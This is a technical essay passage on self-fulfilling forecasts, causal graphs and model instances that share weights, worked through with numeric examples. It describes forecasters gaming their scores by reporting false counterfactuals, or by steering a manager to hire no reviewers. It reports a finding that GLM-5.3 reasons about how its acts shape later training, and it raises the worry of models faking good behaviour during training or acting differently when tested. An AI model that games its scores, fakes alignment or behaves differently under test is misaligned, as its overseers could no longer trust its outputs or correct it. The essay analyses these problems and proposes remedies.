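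Developers can avoid this incentive by collecting outcomes first and then fitting the model to them, which keeps the outcomes fixed during training. Repeating this leads to a forecast of 60% for the petition. If they instead publish each forecast and then reward the model for its score, the reward includes the forecast's effect, and training favours 100%. Kehrenberg and colleagues explain that repeated retraining reaches a stable model if the environment responds smoothly and weakly enough. It is also easier to check that a model is stable than that it is optimal, because checking optimality requires comparing it with every other model, each in the environment it would create.

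### Forecasts that depend on the response

Boeken and colleagues solve the outbreak example by making a separate forecast for each response officials might choose. The model's public forecast is that an outbreak is certain without distancing and impossible with it. Officials then order distancing, and the forecast is correct.

This works because the officials' decision A blocks the only path from the forecast F to the outcome Y in the graph F → A → Y. Given A, the forecast has no further effect on Y. Boeken and colleagues prove that this is the only case in which the graph alone guarantees that a correct forecast exists. If people also choose to stay at home after reading the news, a second path from F to Y bypasses A, and the original problem can return.

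The new forecast includes a probability for the response the officials don't choose, and nobody can test that number. Suppose the true probability of an outbreak is 20% with distancing and 95% without. If the forecaster reports this honestly, the officials choose distancing, and the forecaster's expected penalty is 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16. If it instead reports 99% with distancing and 95% without, the officials see no point in distancing, and the expected penalty is 0.95 × 0.05, or about 0.05. The false 99% is a spurious counterfactual that improves the forecaster's score by letting the outbreak happen.

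Boeken and colleagues offer two remedies. The first applies when the forecast informs someone's decision and affects the outcome only through that decision. One can then reward the forecaster for how well things turn out for that person, and add a small ordinary score for accuracy. The second is to estimate the forecaster's error without the penalty for unpredictability. For example, if the same forecast leads to two independent outcomes y₁ and y₂, the product (p − y₁)(p − y₂) has expected value (p − q)². For the petition, this is lowest at 60%, the honest forecast. The second remedy requires more than one outcome for each forecast, which is usually impossible for an election but easy for a model that serves thousands of people.

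### Instances that share weights

Developers usually run many instances of a model at once. Each has its own input text, random numbers and output, but they all share the same weights. The graph therefore needs one node for the weights, with an arrow to each instance's output.

In the menu example, it was a mistake to treat the model's own act as evidence. It can be correct to do so when the question is about other instances of the model, because the shared weights are a real common cause. Applying Ortega and colleagues' remedy by cutting every arrow into the act also cuts the arrow from the weights, which discards the evidence the act provides about the other instances. Whether to condition on an act therefore depends on whether its link to the other variable exists in the deployed system or only in the training text.

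How much evidence an act provides depends on what the observer already knows about the weights. Let two instances play the prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 3, 2, 1 and 0, using independent random numbers. Suppose the weights make every instance cooperate either 90% of the time or 10% of the time, and an observer considers both equally likely. If one instance cooperates, the probability that the weights are of the cooperative kind rises to 0.9. The other instance then cooperates with probability

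0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82.

If the first instance defects, this probability is 0.18. An evidential agent with the observer's beliefs would value cooperating at 2 × 0.82 = 1.64 and defecting at 1 + 2 × 0.18 = 1.36, so it would cooperate. But if the agent knew that the rate was 90%, it would expect the other instance to cooperate with probability 0.9 whatever it chose itself. Cooperating would then be worth 1.8 and defecting 2.8, so it would defect. As in the tickle defence, knowing more about its own decision rule means that its choice no longer gives it evidence about what the other instance will do.

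The developers choose the weights, so they compare rules that apply to every instance. If every instance cooperates with probability r, the average payoff is 1 + r, so the best rule is always to cooperate.

Three things weaken the link between instances:

- Different instructions or information can lead the same weights to different acts, so a negotiator for the buyer is limited evidence about a negotiator for the seller.
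- Independent random numbers add differences that nobody can predict from the weights.
- An update may reach one instance before the other.

At the opposite extreme, a program that always picks the most probable token should act identically whenever it is given identical text. Anyone who doesn't already know what the program will do can then infer one act from the other.

In earlier research on cooperation, similar agents could often read each other's code or see a score of how similar they were. Meulemans and colleagues let agents learn how similar they are from behaviour, as in their repeated twin dilemma. They point out that developers usually treat a language model's predictions only as a starting point for reinforcement learning, which makes actions more likely if they earned more reward in the past.

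That kind of training can lead instances away from cooperation even though they share weights. Defecting earns 1 more than cooperating whatever the other instance does, so rewarding each instance for its own payoff pushes the cooperation rate r down to 0, and the average payoff falls to 1. This happens because the training estimates the effect of one act while holding the other instance's rule fixed, even though every update changes both rules. If the developers instead reward each instance with the pair's total payoff, cooperating earns 3 + r and defecting earns 2 + r, so r rises to 1.

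### A model that considers its own training

A model's acts can influence later versions of it if developers train on records of those acts. Højmark and Newman (2026), in *GLM-5.3 Sometimes Considers How Train-Time Actions Shape Future Behavior*, report that the language model GLM-5.3 sometimes takes this into account. They work at Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for dangerous behaviour, and noticed this while reading records of standard tests of the model.

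In some of these records, the model considers that developers might train on its output. For example, it reasons that a misaligned act now could make similar acts more likely later, and it uses this in deciding what to do. The researchers call this update-aware reasoning. They weren't trying to produce it, and the tests didn't mention training or future models. Their best guess, which Højmark and Newman give in a longer version of the post, is that it developed during reinforcement learning out of elaborate reasoning about tests and rewards.

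The arrows run from the act to the training data, to the later weights, and then to later acts. Each version of the weights has its own node, so the graph has no cycle. The model doesn't know whether the first arrow exists on a given occasion, because it can't tell whether anyone will train on the record of its act. Even a small chance of this may matter to an agent that cares about later acts. Suppose the record has a 10% chance of being used in training, training on it would raise the later rate of the act by one in a million, and later instances will face the same choice a billion times. The expected effect is then 100 more such acts, compared with the single act the model is deciding on now. This effect is causal, so a causal agent would count it too.

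The report is evidence that a model's beliefs about its own future behaviour can enter its reasoning about a choice. It says this happens occasionally but gives no rate, and a record of reasoning doesn't prove that the reasoning changed the act. One could test this by editing the passage about training and checking whether the act changes, as the grid experiment did for claims about moves. The forum post *training agents on the aftermath of their actions* draws a related distinction between whether a model can explain the consequences of an act and whether this knowledge constrains what it does. It also says that models sometimes describe their successors as future versions of themselves.

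Højmark and Newman worry that a model with bad goals could use the same reasoning to behave well during training and so keep its goals. In the examples they found, the model seemed to treat the goals it was protecting as the ones its developers wanted.

### A complete graph for one assistant

Suppose a company uses a language model to write software. Later instances can ask a person to check their work or continue without a check. At the start of the month, a manager asks one instance to forecast the share of next month's tasks in which later instances will ask for a check, then hires enough reviewers for that share. More reviewers mean shorter waits, and instances ask for checks more often when the wait is short.

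| Variable | Arrows into it come from | What it stands for |
|---|---|---|
| W | nothing in the graph | the weights that all instances use this month and next |
| H | nothing in the graph | how difficult the company's work is |
| C | H | past records that the forecasting instance can read |
| F | W, C, random numbers | the forecast |
| R | F | the number of reviewers |
| Xᵢ | H, R | the task and waiting time that later instance i sees |
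| Aᵢ | W, Xᵢ, random numbers | whether instance i asks for a check |
| W′ | W, all Aᵢ | the weights after the next update |

The forecast is about the acts Aᵢ, but no arrow leads from them back to F, because the acts come later. The forecasting instance has to predict them from W and C. Every arrow runs forward in time, so the graph has no cycle and gives exactly one distribution, even if the forecast is wrong.

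The graph also has no arrow from H to F, because the forecasting instance knows only the records. Much of the model's training text came from people who knew more about their workplace than they wrote down, so a confident forecast in that text was evidence about the work. The instance has no such extra knowledge, so a number it has just written should not change its estimate of H. Giving it complete records matters more than asking it to be careful, because complete records leave less for it to infer wrongly.

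W has arrows to F and to every Aᵢ because the forecaster and the later instances use the same weights. In a mechanised graph, W would determine the decision rule of each. The company can therefore estimate the later acts without relying on the model's self-reports. It can run the same weights on 200 test tasks for each of two waiting times and count the requests for a check. If the true rate is 30%, the standard error is about 3 percentage points. This test measures the decision rule directly, but the results will be misleading if the model behaves differently when it detects a test.

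The forecast can change what it describes because of the arrow from F to R. Suppose the manager responds to a forecast of p by hiring reviewers for that share of the tasks, and later instances then ask for a check in a share 0.2 + 0.5p of them. Only a forecast of 40% comes true. If last month's reviewers covered 20% of the tasks, the records show a rate of 30%. Announcing 30% would raise the rate to 35%, so the forecaster can't just copy the records.

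It would be better to make a separate forecast for each staffing level: 30% with reviewers for one fifth of the tasks, and 50% with reviewers for three fifths. These numbers stay correct whichever level the manager chooses, because R blocks the only path of arrows from F to the later acts. The company also shouldn't show the forecast to the later instances, because that would add an arrow from F to Xᵢ that bypasses R. An instance that reads that it will probably ask for a check might ask for one only because it read that.

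W′ has no arrow from F because the company leaves the forecast out of the training data. The acts have arrows to W′ because developers may want to learn from them. An instance that reasons like GLM-5.3 may take this into account. The company also waits until the end of the month to install W′. Otherwise, some later instances would have different weights from the forecaster, and the tests on W would no longer apply to them.

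The graph has no node for a reward, because the choice of reward could give the forecaster a reason to change the result. If the company scored one forecast for the whole month with the Brier score on a single randomly chosen task, the honest forecast of 40% would have an expected penalty of 0.24. Announcing 0% would lower the rate of checks to 20% and the expected penalty to 0.20, so the forecaster would do best by persuading the manager to hire no reviewers. Scoring the forecast against the share across 1,000 independent tasks almost removes this incentive, because the part of the penalty that comes from unpredictability becomes a thousandth as large, and the best-scoring forecast is 39.98%.

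The right variable to intervene on depends on who is asking. The manager wants to know the effects of a staffing level, so the intervention sets R and leaves the weights unchanged. A developer choosing between models sets the weights, W, which changes both the forecast and every later act. A later instance deciding whether to ask for a check can set only its own act, Aᵢ. That act may be evidence about what the other instances will do, but only to the extent that the instance is still unsure how its weights respond to such a task.
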